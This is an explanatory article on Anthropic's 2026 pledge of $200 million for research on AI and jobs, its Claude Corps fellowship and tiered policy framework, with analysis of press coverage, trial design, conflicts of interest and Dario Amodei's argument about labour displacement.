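# Anthropic's $200 million pledge for research on AI and jobs, and the policies proposed with it

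## What Anthropic announced in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, committed $200 million to research on how to prepare society for AI's effects on jobs. With the pledge, it published policy proposals for the United States. The proposals range from measures for an economy that still looks normal, such as training grants, to ideas for one in which a large part of the workforce can no longer earn a living. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the same day about the support people would need if AI permanently reduced the demand for their work.

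Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its model Claude answers questions, writes text and computer code, and carries out longer tasks for paying businesses. Amodei had been warning about job losses for at least a year before the pledge. In May 2025, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. More than a year later, unemployment is still close to 4%, but the five-year period runs until May 2030.

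The announcements came over two days. On Wednesday 10 June, Amodei posted the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on his own website, and Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework, 14 pages of recommendations to the US government. In an announcement also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company pledged $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which is to pay for trials and evaluations of promising policies, and $150 million for a national fellowship for people early in their careers. The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches 'Claude Corps' With $150M Pledge* dates the opening of the fellowship, named Claude Corps, to 11 June. Anthropic promised a year of paid work at American nonprofits to 1,000 fellows. In a separate proposal, also with the essay's title, Anthropic called for independent evaluation of the most powerful AI models and for government authority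 to block or deter the release of dangerous ones.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) had announced that investors were putting in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, $200 million is about a day and a half of revenue. On 1 June, the company had confidentially sent a draft of the filing required for a share sale to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (it has since filed publicly). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

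Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had just published a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), dated 8 June, lists as one of OpenAI's three main goals a faster-growing economy whose gains are "widely shared". It is much less specific than Anthropic's document, with no unemployment thresholds and no list of policies, even though politicians and AI executives were already discussing public ownership of shares in AI companies.

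### Displacement, unemployment and the labour share

Displacement means the loss of a job, or of demand for a kind of work, because AI does it instead. It can happen without a dismissal, as when an agency stops sending work to a freelance translator. Displacement is enduring if demand for human labour stays lower afterwards.

Anthropic proposes to judge how bad displacement has become mainly by the unemployment rate. This is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force, which includes only people who have work or are looking for it, so the rate leaves out people without jobs who aren't looking. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official monthly report, counts people as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available to start one, and had actively searched in the previous four weeks. People waiting for an employer to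 recall them from a layoff count even if they haven't searched. When Anthropic made its announcement, the latest rate was 4.3%, for May 2026, with 7.3 million people unemployed in a labour force of 170.1 million.

Another 6.2 million people wanted a job that month but were outside the labour force, because they had not searched recently or could not start work. Counting them as unemployed would give a rate of about 7.7%. A further 4.8 million were working part-time because they could not get full-time hours, and they count as employed in the official rate.

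The unemployment rate can therefore fall while the job market weakens. In November 2026 it dropped to 4.0% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the drop to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. These figures alone don't show that AI was responsible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics regards a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only at around 122,000, so a loss of 6,000 is close to no change. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), pointed out that with almost no net immigration, even slow job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising. But a worker who stops looking for a job after AI takes over her occupation would also no longer be counted as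 unemployed.

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings, machines and data centres. In an invented example, a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, then AI doubles its income to 200 while wages rise to 80. Workers earn a third more, possibly without anyone losing a job, but the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. In its framework, Anthropic asks governments to track the labour share alongside unemployment, wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, because pay and security can erode while people keep their jobs. A falling labour share also creates a budget problem for the United States, which taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital.

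### The three tiers

The framework matches its recommendations to three levels of unemployment, which Anthropic calls tiers. Its policies include capital accounts, which are investment accounts that someone else opens for a person and makes the first deposit in, giving that person a share of future growth. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. A retention tax credit lowers an employer's taxes if it reassigns workers instead of dismissing them. Unemployment insurance is the existing state-run American system of temporary weekly payments to people who have lost a job.

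| Tier | Unemployment | Aim | Main policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline economy | About 5%, with many workers having to change jobs | Prepare for disruption and give families a share in AI's gains | Capital accounts for all; wage insurance; retention tax credits; training grants; easier entry to licensed occupations; better job matching |
| 2. Recession-level disruption | About 10% | Expand temporary income support and retraining | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically; help for the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out; rules and incentives that slow displacement |
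| 3. Transformative disruption | Above any historical peak | Deepen existing support and build new ways to redistribute income | Longer and broader versions of the support above; public money for care, teaching and community work; new taxes and basic income as candidates for study |

Based on the May 2026 labour force, 5% unemployment would mean 8.5 million people out of work, about 1.2 million more than in that month. Ten per cent would mean 17 million, nearly 10 million more than in May. Anthropic gives no figure for the "historical peaks" that mark the start of tier 3, an awkward gap because the unemployment rate is the scheme's main trigger.

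Anthropic also wants some measures in every scenario, regardless of tier. Statistical agencies would get more money and run new surveys on AI. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to report how customers use their systems and what happens to workers as a result. A small government unit would track AI's spread across sectors and warn when a response was needed. States would also replace the old computer systems behind unemployment insurance, many of which could not handle the volume of claims during the pandemic.

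Most of the policies Anthropic lists under Tier 1, which it calls the baseline economy, are meant for the present. The tier is easy to mistake for a future stage because the Associated Press described it as one in which unemployment "reaches" 5%, and the rate was 4.3%. Money in capital accounts, for example, grows slowly, so an account that the government opens only after layoffs begin will hold little when its owner needs it.

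Across the tiers, Anthropic distinguishes between a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles down again, and what it calls an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human labour is "significantly and persistently lower". A temporary shock calls for temporary help, which the government withdraws as hiring recovers. An enduring restructuring needs permanent arrangements, and some of the temporary measures could do harm by tying people's incomes more tightly to jobs that are not coming back. A subsidy for keeping staff on is a likely example, because it makes much less sense when no recovery is expected. Anthropic therefore expects some tier 1 and tier 2 measures to be phased out if the economy moves towards tier 3.

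The tiers sort disruptions by size, but a shock differs from a restructuring in how long it lasts. Unemployment of 10% could look much the same in the monthly figures for a year or more, whether a financial crash or AI caused it. A smaller loss of jobs could be permanent and never register as serious. If two million more Americans had been out of work and searching in May 2026, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.5%, barely outside tier 1, even if none of them ever found a job again. The other indicators that Anthropic wants governments to watch would help, but it does not set thresholds for them.

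### What the news reports said and what the documents say

Many people probably learned of these proposals from a story that Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press wrote on 10 June. Newspapers around the country ran it, some under the agency's own headline, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). Huamani wrote that Amodei's essay expanded on his position that the government "should promise economic support" for people whom AI hurts financially.

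Amodei's essay is more conditional. He predicted that if displacement turns out to be large, and if it permanently drives down the demand for labour, incentives for employers and workers will not be enough, and it will "likely be necessary" to support the incomes of a large part of the workforce over the long term. Huamani did report the condition about permanence further down. "Promise" is also a defensible reading, since a government can promise today to act if something happens later, and Anthropic does want it to design the responses in advance. Still, a reader who stopped at Huamani's second paragraph would have thought Amodei had made a demand that is not in the essay.

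Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies", presumably including Anthropic, or a higher tax on capital gains (the profit from selling shares and other assets) could finance a basic income. In the framework, Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it did not specify a rate, base or date for any tax. Taxes on AI companies were one of several possible sources of revenue for the worst of the three scenarios, and some of the others, such as a general tax on consumption, would not single out AI companies. Fortune's headline for the story, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (2026), therefore overstates the proposal. *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs* (Mealha, 2026) is more accurate in saying that taxes on AI firms "could one day" fund a basic income.

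A worse distortion appeared in India, where Business Today (2026) reported that Amodei "believes job losses are not temporary" and supported this with a quotation that begins "AI still causes significant enduring job loss". In the essay, those words follow "a decent possibility that, despite all our efforts". Omitting that qualification turns a possibility that Amodei wants people to prepare for into something he believes will happen.

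Some of the confusion comes from Anthropic's own wording. In the framework, Anthropic writes that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if its capabilities keep advancing. In the announcement that introduced the framework, it writes more strongly that if AI brings unprecedented abundance, "it's likely" that AI will have acted as a general substitute for labour. A reporter working from the announcement could reasonably have formed a gloomier view than one working from the framework.

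Anthropic is most cautious about tier 3, which drew the headlines. On that tier's new taxes and ways of redistributing income, it writes, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario." Instead, it lists options. Those for raising revenue include levies on the use of AI, and those for distributing it include a basic income, public investment funds with stakes in AI, and much larger capital accounts. Anthropic writes that some of these are more promising than others, without ranking them, and that it plans to fund the research needed to determine which.

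## The research fund and the fellowship

When Anthropic announced its $200 million research fund in June, "scant details" were available, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2026) carried the next day. Anthropic published the fund's rules six weeks later, on 22 July, in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

The money is for researchers outside the company to test ways of preparing people for AI's economic effects, including many of the policies in the framework. Anthropic wants a good part of this work to be randomised trials, which assign people or firms at random to a programme or a comparison group. Researchers can then attribute to the programme any later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance. The agenda has five priorities, each with several possible projects.

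| Priority | Example of a project |
|---|---|
| How workplaces adopt AI | Assign teams by lot to AI systems that workers helped to design or to systems chosen from above, and compare the results |
| Helping people change jobs | Try out apprenticeships for professions in which AI takes over the junior tasks |
| Income support | Extend unemployment benefits automatically for people from a hard-hit industry or occupation |
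| Workers' stakes in AI-driven growth | Compare different designs of capital account in large randomised trials |
| Public investment | Offer guaranteed public-service jobs to people who have lost work or gone without it for a long time |

Anthropic plans to spend mainly on projects of $5 million to $30 million. It will spend more on exceptional ones and will not directly fund anything under $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply. An individual can lead a project, but only through an institution of that kind. Applicants can be anywhere in the world, although Anthropic says its suggestions lean towards the United States. It also welcomes ideas outside the five priorities.

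Government agencies, employers and unions are not on the list of eligible applicants, but many of the projects cannot happen without them. A university can't lengthen a state's unemployment benefits or cut a company's taxes, so a trial of either would need a willing state government and perhaps a new law. Researchers could imitate a retention tax credit more quickly by paying employers out of the grant, but employers might respond differently to a temporary payment from a university than to a permanent change in the tax code.

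Anthropic also wants researchers to publish findings at milestones, because AI could change the economy faster than academic journals publish. But early findings can mislead. If a programme has no effect, researchers who test it once, using the conventional threshold, have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they test at five evenly spaced points as the data come in, the chance that at least one test wrongly finds an effect rises to about 14%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from the early tests, but they can do little about programmes that take time to work. People on a year-long course have less time for paid work than people who kept looking for jobs, so even an excellent course can look like a failure after six months.

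The agenda's boldest suggestion is what Anthropic calls a "fire drill". Researchers would choose some promising employment programmes and expand them very quickly for job seekers in one state, as if mass layoffs had already begun. Some American programmes that train people for jobs in a particular industry have good results, but they are usually small, and their success may depend on a few gifted teachers or close ties with local employers. A programme that finds jobs for 200 graduates a year might not be able to do so for 20,000, and it would be much better to learn that before an emergency.

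### From small grants to large ones

The fund replaces a much smaller scheme. Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025, about a month after Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. It offered economists, data scientists and doctoral students grants of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credit, and asked them to share their findings within six months. Anthropic also planned policy meetings with Georgetown University in Washington and the London School of Economics, and extended the grants to European researchers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, the programme was also meant to expand the Economic Index, the company's data on how people use Claude.

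Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. It believes its money can do the most in large, ambitious projects, and it found that it could not easily expand its capacity to manage many small grants at once. The second reason is believable, since $200 million would pay for 4,000 grants of $50,000 each, with at least as many applications to read.

The purpose of the funding has changed along with its size. Most of the research that Anthropic wanted in 2025 would have measured AI's effects on work and productivity, which an economist with a good dataset can sometimes do in six months. The new fund is mainly for testing what governments and employers could do in response. That takes longer, because a study of whether a three-year income changes how people live can't be completed in six months.

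A doctoral student with a clever idea who needs $30,000 no longer has anywhere to apply. Anthropic is interested in partners that could run a whole programme of small pilots, which could partly fill this gap. A university could in principle take $5 million and divide it among 50 teams.

As of early December 2026, no award from the fund appears to be public. In late November, Anthropic's page for the fund, *Economic Futures*, listed the five priorities but no recipients. In June, Anthropic promised more news "soon on our first pilot program", but nearly six months later that pilot does not seem to have appeared. The July agenda is about pilots that other organisations might run.

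Four and a half months without an announced grant is slower than in 2025, when Anthropic planned to make its first awards about seven weeks after launch. But a $20 million experiment needs far more preparation than a study of existing data, especially if a state government has to agree to it. The wait is not yet a sign that anything has gone wrong, though a year without a grant would be.

### What $200 million can buy

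The fund would pay for about seven projects at $30 million each, or 40 at $5 million each. Whether that is a lot depends on what each project gives people, and giving cash is expensive. Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years costs $36 million before any spending on staff or surveys, which is already above the top of Anthropic's usual range.

A trial of that size can also miss effects that matter. Suppose that 1,000 people receive the payments, another 1,000 receive nothing, and about 60% of each group would have a job at the end if the payments made no difference. The two employment rates still won't be identical, because the lottery will by luck put a few more successful job seekers into one group than the other. With 1,000 people in each, the typical size of this accidental gap (the standard error) is about 2.2 percentage points. Researchers usually treat a gap as real only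 when it is about twice as large as that, or 4.3 points. If the true effect were exactly 4.3 points, luck would push the measured gap below the bar half the time. To have an 80% chance of clearing the bar, the true effect needs to be about 2.8 times the standard error:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people with a job and n is the number of people in each group. With p at 0.6 and n at 1,000, the formula gives about 6 percentage points. Precision grows with the square root of the number of people, so a trial with ten times as many people is only about three times as precise. The table shows the result for several trial sizes and the cost, at each size, of paying one of the two groups $1,000 a month per person for three years.

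| People in each group | Smallest detectable effect on employment | Cost of the payments |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 points | $9 million |
| 1,000 | 6 points | $36 million |
| 2,500 | 4 points | $90 million |
| 10,000 | 2 points | $360 million |

In a national programme with 100 million recipients, an effect of 3 points would mean three million more or fewer people with jobs. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would miss an effect of that size about seven times in ten, and newspapers might then report that the payments had "no effect" on work. To detect it reliably, researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group, and the payments alone would cost about $150 million, three-quarters of the fund.

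Researchers can get more from the money by enlarging the comparison group, whose members cost little. Two American nonprofits have already run a trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50 a month. The small payments came to $3.6 million, and the larger comparison group lowers the smallest detectable effect from about 6 points to just over 5 on the same assumptions. Records of people's earlier employment can also lower it. If those records account for half of the variation in who has a job later, the smallest detectable effect falls from about 6 points to a little over 4.

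Anthropic, however, wants income support payments that last longer and are high enough to live on. At $2,000 a month for five years, each person would cost $120,000, and a $30 million grant would cover 250 people with nothing left for research. A trial of that size would be a poor way to settle whether people work less, but it could still help answer Anthropic's other questions, such as how people spend their time when they don't need a job, or what happens to their families.

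Cheaper programmes are much easier to test. If a new way of matching people to vacancies costs $500 a person, a $5 million grant could pay for 10,000 people, enough to detect a change of about 2 points. The workplace experiments are also cheap per person, but workers in one firm share managers, customers and luck, so 100 employees of the same firm provide less evidence than 100 people from different firms. If each group in a trial had 10,000 workers, in 100 firms of 100 people, and differences between firms accounted for 5% of the variation in who keeps a job, the smallest detectable effect would be nearly 5 points instead of 2. For this kind of experiment, recruiting more firms helps much more than recruiting more workers in each firm.

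Even a large and precise trial can give the wrong answer about a national policy, because the people in it are a tiny part of the labour market. For example, coaching might help 1,000 job seekers write better applications, so that 60 more of them find work. If the number of vacancies hasn't changed, some of those 60 have taken jobs that other people would have got. The trial's results would include the 60 successes but miss the losses, which would fall mostly on people outside the trial. If some of the people who lost out were in the comparison group, the results would overstate the benefit of coaching even more.

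The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this in France, in a study published in 2013. They varied the share of young graduates in each area who received help with finding a job, from none to all. Those who got help were more likely to find work, but partly at the expense of other unemployed graduates nearby.

Wages and prices can also shift. Retraining 500,000 people as electricians might affect what electricians earn, which retraining 1,000 wouldn't do. A basic income for everyone would raise spending in every town and require taxes, but a trial funded with outside money doesn't tax anyone. To measure these effects, researchers have to assign whole towns or counties instead of individuals. The number of places then limits the precision, and a good trial needs dozens.

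This is the best argument for the fire drill, but it also makes the fire drill expensive. With 7.3 million Americans unemployed in May, an average state had about 146,000. A $30 million grant comes to roughly $200 for each of them. If training cost $5,000 per person, the grant would pay for 6,000 places, enough for about 4% of the state's unemployed. So Anthropic would need a small state, a cheap programme, or a government willing to put in most of the money. Researchers could compare a single state only with its neighbours. They would learn more if the programme reached the state's counties in a random order, so that they could compare the early counties with those still waiting.

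The fund therefore looks better suited to research on job matching, training and the delivery of benefits, where it could answer many questions, than to research on basic income. It can add to what earlier basic income trials found about the people who receive payments, but it is too small to show what would happen if a country paid everyone.

### Claude Corps

The fellowship is further along. In *Introducing Claude Corps*, Anthropic said it would train the 1,000 fellows to use Claude before placing them, and that at least 400 nonprofits would host them. The first hosts named include a food bank north of Houston, the YMCA in Charlotte, North Carolina, and a group in Key Largo that surveys coral reefs.

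Fellows earn $85,000 plus benefits and need no degree or coding experience. Their projects are modest and practical. *Prospective Hosts*, Anthropic's guide for nonprofits, gives the examples of a legal aid clinic that wants to direct callers to the right kind of help and a housing organisation that wants summaries of its inspection reports.

Three organisations run the scheme. Anthropic pays for it and sets the strategy. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, employs the fellows. Social Finance, a nonprofit that also manages investments, looks after the money and measures the results. CodePath's chief executive, Michael Ellison, told the Associated Press that he had long thought about redesigning AmeriCorps for the age of AI. AmeriCorps is the federal agency for volunteer service, and the Trump administration cut it severely in 2025.

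The first group of about 100 fellows was due to start on 19 October 2026 with two weeks of online training, followed by a week together in San Francisco. *Prospective Fellows*, Anthropic's guide for applicants, still gave those dates in early November, but no public report seems to confirm that the group started or how large it was. If the schedule held, fellows reached their nonprofits around 9 November and have been there for about four weeks. Another 300 are to start in March 2027 and the last 600 in August 2027.

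The budget looks adequate for what Anthropic has promised, though the company has not published a breakdown. It works out at $150,000 a fellow. Salaries for 1,000 fellows come to $85 million. Each host receives $10,000 towards its costs, which makes $4 million for 400 hosts, and up to $2,500 of Claude licences and credits for each fellow adds at most $2.5 million. That leaves $58.5 million. If benefits and payroll taxes add a quarter to the salaries, they take about $21 million of it. The remaining $37 million or so has to cover recruitment, relocation, training, travel to two week-long gatherings, the staff of the partner organisations and the evaluation.

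At that price, the fellowship would be hard to extend to everyone who might need it. A corps of 100,000 fellows, equal to a little over 1% of the Americans who were unemployed in May, would cost $15 billion a year. Anthropic hopes to expand the program "far beyond 1,000 fellows", and its president, Daniela Amodei (Dario Amodei's sister), said an evaluation after the first year would help decide whether it continues.

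Social Finance says its duties include both leading that evaluation and supporting the expansion of Claude Corps. This is a weakness in the evaluation, because Social Finance would have a reason to hope the programme works.

Anthropic has promised to rigorously measure fellows' careers and hosts' progress, but has not described a comparison group. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would be misleading, because interviewers pick the people most likely to do well anyway. If there are more suitable finalists than places, Anthropic could choose among them by lottery. If 1,000 finalists won places and 1,000 lost the draw, and about 85% of those who lost were in work a year later, the evaluation could detect an effect on employment as small as about 4.5 percentage points.

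### Who controls the research

Anthropic is paying people to study the effects of a technology it sells. This conflict of interest is clearest in the research on taxes. Under the fourth priority, Anthropic invites studies of taxes on corporate profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, including who would bear the cost of taxes on AI. Anthropic could owe several of these taxes. If researchers found that a tax on AI use fell mostly on customers and workers, the company could use that finding to argue against the tax. Readers would then have reason to examine the finding more closely, even though it might well be correct.

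A funder can also shape research by leaving topics out of its agenda. In the framework, Anthropic considers rules and incentives to slow displacement once unemployment reaches about 10%. The agenda includes tax credits for keeping workers on and the effect of taxes on AI adoption, but none of the suggested projects would directly test a limit on how fast companies deploy AI. Researchers are free to propose one, though they may guess that Anthropic isn't looking for it.

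In the agenda, Anthropic does not name the people who will choose the projects or say whether any of them will come from outside the company. Other funders have been more open. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation that gives grants to economists, named its five advisers in its 2024 call for research on AI and work, *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation*. They included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman. Three of the five had posts at the centre, so the panel was hardly independent, but applicants and readers could see who was on it. The centre later announced grants to 12 scholars for five projects.

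The agenda also has no rules on who will hold the data or whether Anthropic can review papers before publication. Anthropic would like partners who produce early public results, which is encouraging, but this preference does not give researchers a right to publish whatever they find.

For comparison, OpenAI (2026) opened a scheme for outside economists two days before Anthropic's pledge and spelled out its terms. Researchers receive $25,000, a monthly allowance for an assistant, and data on how people use OpenAI's products, under a confidentiality agreement. They decide on the design and analysis, but must share interim findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication through its review, which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are reasonable when a company hands over data about its customers, but OpenAI could use "appropriate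 context" to ask researchers to soften an unwelcome conclusion.

Many of Anthropic's trials would not need the company's data. Researchers can use state employment records, which Anthropic does not control, to check whether people found work after a course. This makes independence easier to arrange than in OpenAI's scheme, provided that the grant contracts protect it.

The best evidence on how company funding affects research comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable results and conclusions more often than studies with other sponsors. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A well-run study can still favour its sponsor if, for example, it compares a new drug with a weak alternative.

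That evidence applies only partly to Anthropic. A drug company pays for tests of its own product, whereas most of Anthropic's money would pay for tests of public policies, which it doesn't sell. Anthropic has no obvious interest in whether wage insurance works better than a training grant. The comparison with drug companies is closest for the tax studies and for workplace experiments that might use Claude.

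Some well-known safeguards would help and cost little. Researchers can register their methods and main outcomes before a trial begins, and contracts can guarantee their right to publish without the funder's approval. Outside experts could choose at least the tax projects. Anthropic has announced no awards yet, so it still has time to publish such rules before the first results appear.

Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, wants governments to study AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving that to the companies. That would be better if governments did it, and a state legislature is more likely to trust results that a public agency paid for. But trials with thousands of people are rare because they are expensive, and a trial with a self-interested sponsor is worth having if other researchers can check it.

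### The fox and the henhouse

DeVaan's best-known objection appears in Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, an Associated Press story about Claude Corps. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she said, meaning that AI companies can't be responsible for regulating themselves or deciding what they owe to society. She also doubted that any of them would set aside enough of its profits for everyone AI affects.

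The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* narrowed this to the complaint that Anthropic is training nonprofits to depend on its product. DeVaan did not say that in Gamboa's story, but the complaint deserves a separate answer.

Anthropic largely agrees with her broader objection, at least in its published statements. It wrote in June that voluntary action by companies is no substitute for a government response, and it asked for governments to have the authority to block dangerous AI models. Daniela Amodei defended the research by saying that nobody can understand the disruption "if we don't study it, publish it and talk about it". The problem remains that Anthropic alone decided how much to give and for what. The pledge is no replacement for a tax, which would leave those decisions to elected governments.

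Some facts support the complaint about dependence. A nonprofit must already subscribe to Claude's discounted plan for charities before it can host a fellow. The fellows learn to build with Claude, and their tools may still need a paid subscription after they leave. Hosts own everything fellows make, which is useful, but moving a tool that depends on Claude to a competitor's model could take some work.

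Claude Corps would be a very expensive way to win customers, though. Anthropic is spending an average of $375,000 on each of 400 nonprofits, and a food bank on a discounted plan will probably never pay back more than a small part of that. The company might gain more from the goodwill, and from 1,000 young people who know its product well and move on to other employers. The nonprofits can also benefit. Many of them lack the staff and money to adopt AI by themselves, as The Next Web acknowledged. Anthropic could answer most of the criticism by letting fellows use whichever company's model suited the job.

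### Timing and scale

Anthropic announced both commitments within two weeks of confidentially filing to go public. The Next Web called the timing deliberate and the fellowship a "narrative play as much as a product play". A reputation for responsibility may well help Anthropic sell shares, but nobody outside the company can check its motives.

There is also evidence that the share sale doesn't explain everything. The first research grants and Amodei's warnings about jobs came about a year earlier. Telling investors that the company's product may cause mass unemployment, and that governments may need to tax the company for it, is an odd way to attract them, although it does advertise how powerful the product is. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that some of the company's choices might seem to conflict with its commercial interests and that it would be open about this.

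Outsiders can check whether the $200 million gets spent, but Anthropic set no deadline for spending it in either the June announcement or the July agenda. The money would come to $50 million a year over four years, or $20 million a year over ten, which is less than the cost of one large project.

The $200 million pledge is small for a company of Anthropic's size. It equaled about a day and a half of revenue in May and only about 26 hours' worth by the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. The fund and the fellowship together come to $350 million, which is less than two days of revenue at the third-quarter rate and under 0.04% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May.

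However, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Its seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could eventually be far more than either commitment, but the founders are free to choose the causes.

The $200 million is a large sum for research, and one well-designed trial can influence policy for decades. It would do very little as direct aid to people who lose their jobs, since dividing it among the 7.3 million Americans who were unemployed in May would give each of them about $27.

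## Amodei's argument for government support

Governments have usually treated growth as fragile. Taxing more to reduce inequality may slow the economy, so they have to decide how much growth they are willing to give up. In the June essay, Amodei accepts that this has generally been right, but he suspects that AI will change it. His argument has six steps:

1. AI may substitute for human thinking in general, whereas earlier technologies replaced particular skills.
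2. AI may also change the economy much faster than earlier technologies did.
3. If AI becomes far better than people at most cognitive tasks, growth could be extremely fast, especially if AI helps to build better AI.
4. For the same reasons, job losses could be larger than in the past, and they could last.
5. If growth is fast while demand for labour falls, the hard problem is sharing the gains.
6. If the fall in demand is large and permanent, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, and growth should provide the tax base to pay for it.

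Every step of the argument is conditional. The first two are predictions about the technology, which Amodei qualifies with "may". The next two depend on those predictions, and the fifth requires both fast growth and falling demand for labour. The sixth also requires the fall in demand to be permanent. Amodei is describing a possible future economy, not that of 2026, in which unemployment is low.

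Some of the steps can also hold without the others. If growth is fast and demand for labour holds up, few people will need long-term support. If demand for labour falls without much growth, many people will need support and governments will have little new income to pay for it. Amodei says almost nothing about the second case, though it would be the worst for workers.

Amodei thinks people have misunderstood him, and one of his two clarifications is that lasting displacement is "undesirable and dangerous" and that companies and governments should do all they can to minimise it. He says that Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with the staff they have, though its control over this is limited. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he conceded that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to cut costs.

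Amodei also clarifies that income does not supply purpose. He considers meaning and agency more important than money in the end, and he doubts that policy can provide them directly. He is optimistic that people can find purpose even if machines surpass them at everything, as he thinks chess players already do. Policy can give them time to do so by slowing job losses and supporting those affected. This is partly why he is willing to accept inefficient incentives to keep people in work. He expects AI's productivity gains to offset their cost.

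### Why work has usually recovered

Economists have two standard reasons for doubting that machines will leave people without work. One is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can write 400 reports or handle 40 customer calls in an hour, while a person can write 2 reports or handle 4 calls. The AI is better at both. But if the person spends an hour on calls instead of reports, they write 2 fewer reports and free six minutes of the AI's time, enough for it to write 40. An employer therefore gains by hiring the person, as long as AI time is scarce.

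The same example shows that the person's pay could still fall very low. The person's hour saves six minutes of AI time, so no employer will pay more for it than those six minutes cost. The person can earn at most $30 an hour if the AI rents for $300 an hour, and at most $3 if the rent falls to $30. An hour's pay would still buy 40 reports, because their price would have fallen too, but it would buy much less housing. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of Italians, who earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would if they were alone in it, but allows that wages could still fall to zero.

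The other reason is the Jevons paradox. The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that as steam engines needed less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal in total, because steam power had become cheap enough for many new uses. Something similar can happen to labour. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer 10 hours and costs $1,000, and clients order 1,000 a year, which makes 10,000 hours of work. AI then cuts the time to one hour and the price to $100. If clients now order 15,000 contracts a year, lawyers have 15,000 hours of work, 50% more than before, but if clients order only 4,000, lawyers have 60% less work than before.

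So the paradox protects an occupation only if demand grows faster than productivity. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) pointed out in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* that this can't continue forever, because people who spent more and more on one thing as its price fell would eventually spend their whole budget on it. In farming, the demand for labour did eventually fall. By Amodei's figures, about 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now. Farmers' descendants found work because there were other things that people could do and machines couldn't.

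### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepts this history and thinks AI could follow the same course, but he "would bet pretty strongly against it". In his account of farming, machines first made farmers better at their work. Then they took over parts of it, and farmers did more of the rest. A person who does only 10% of a job can do ten times as much of that 10%, so total output rises tenfold. If the person's part shrinks to 1%, output can rise a hundredfold. But if that part shrinks to nothing, the person adds nothing. Pay could therefore rise for years as machines take over a job, then fall suddenly when they can do all of it.

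He gives several reasons why AI may be different. It is developing too fast for people to adapt easily. It covers a wide range of mental abilities, so when someone loses a job in finance, AI may also have taken similar jobs in consulting and law, along with any new jobs that would normally have appeared. AI companies also look for gaps in what their models can do and train the next model to fill them, so people may not keep the last 10% of a job for long. And AI seems to be overtaking the least able workers first and moving up to the most able. Retraining helps people who have the wrong skills, but he fears it would do less for people whose general ability AI has overtaken.

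On comparative advantage, he argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with a person could make hiring one pointless. In the example above, an employer who would have to spend $5 an hour on supervision won't hire someone whose work is worth at most $3.

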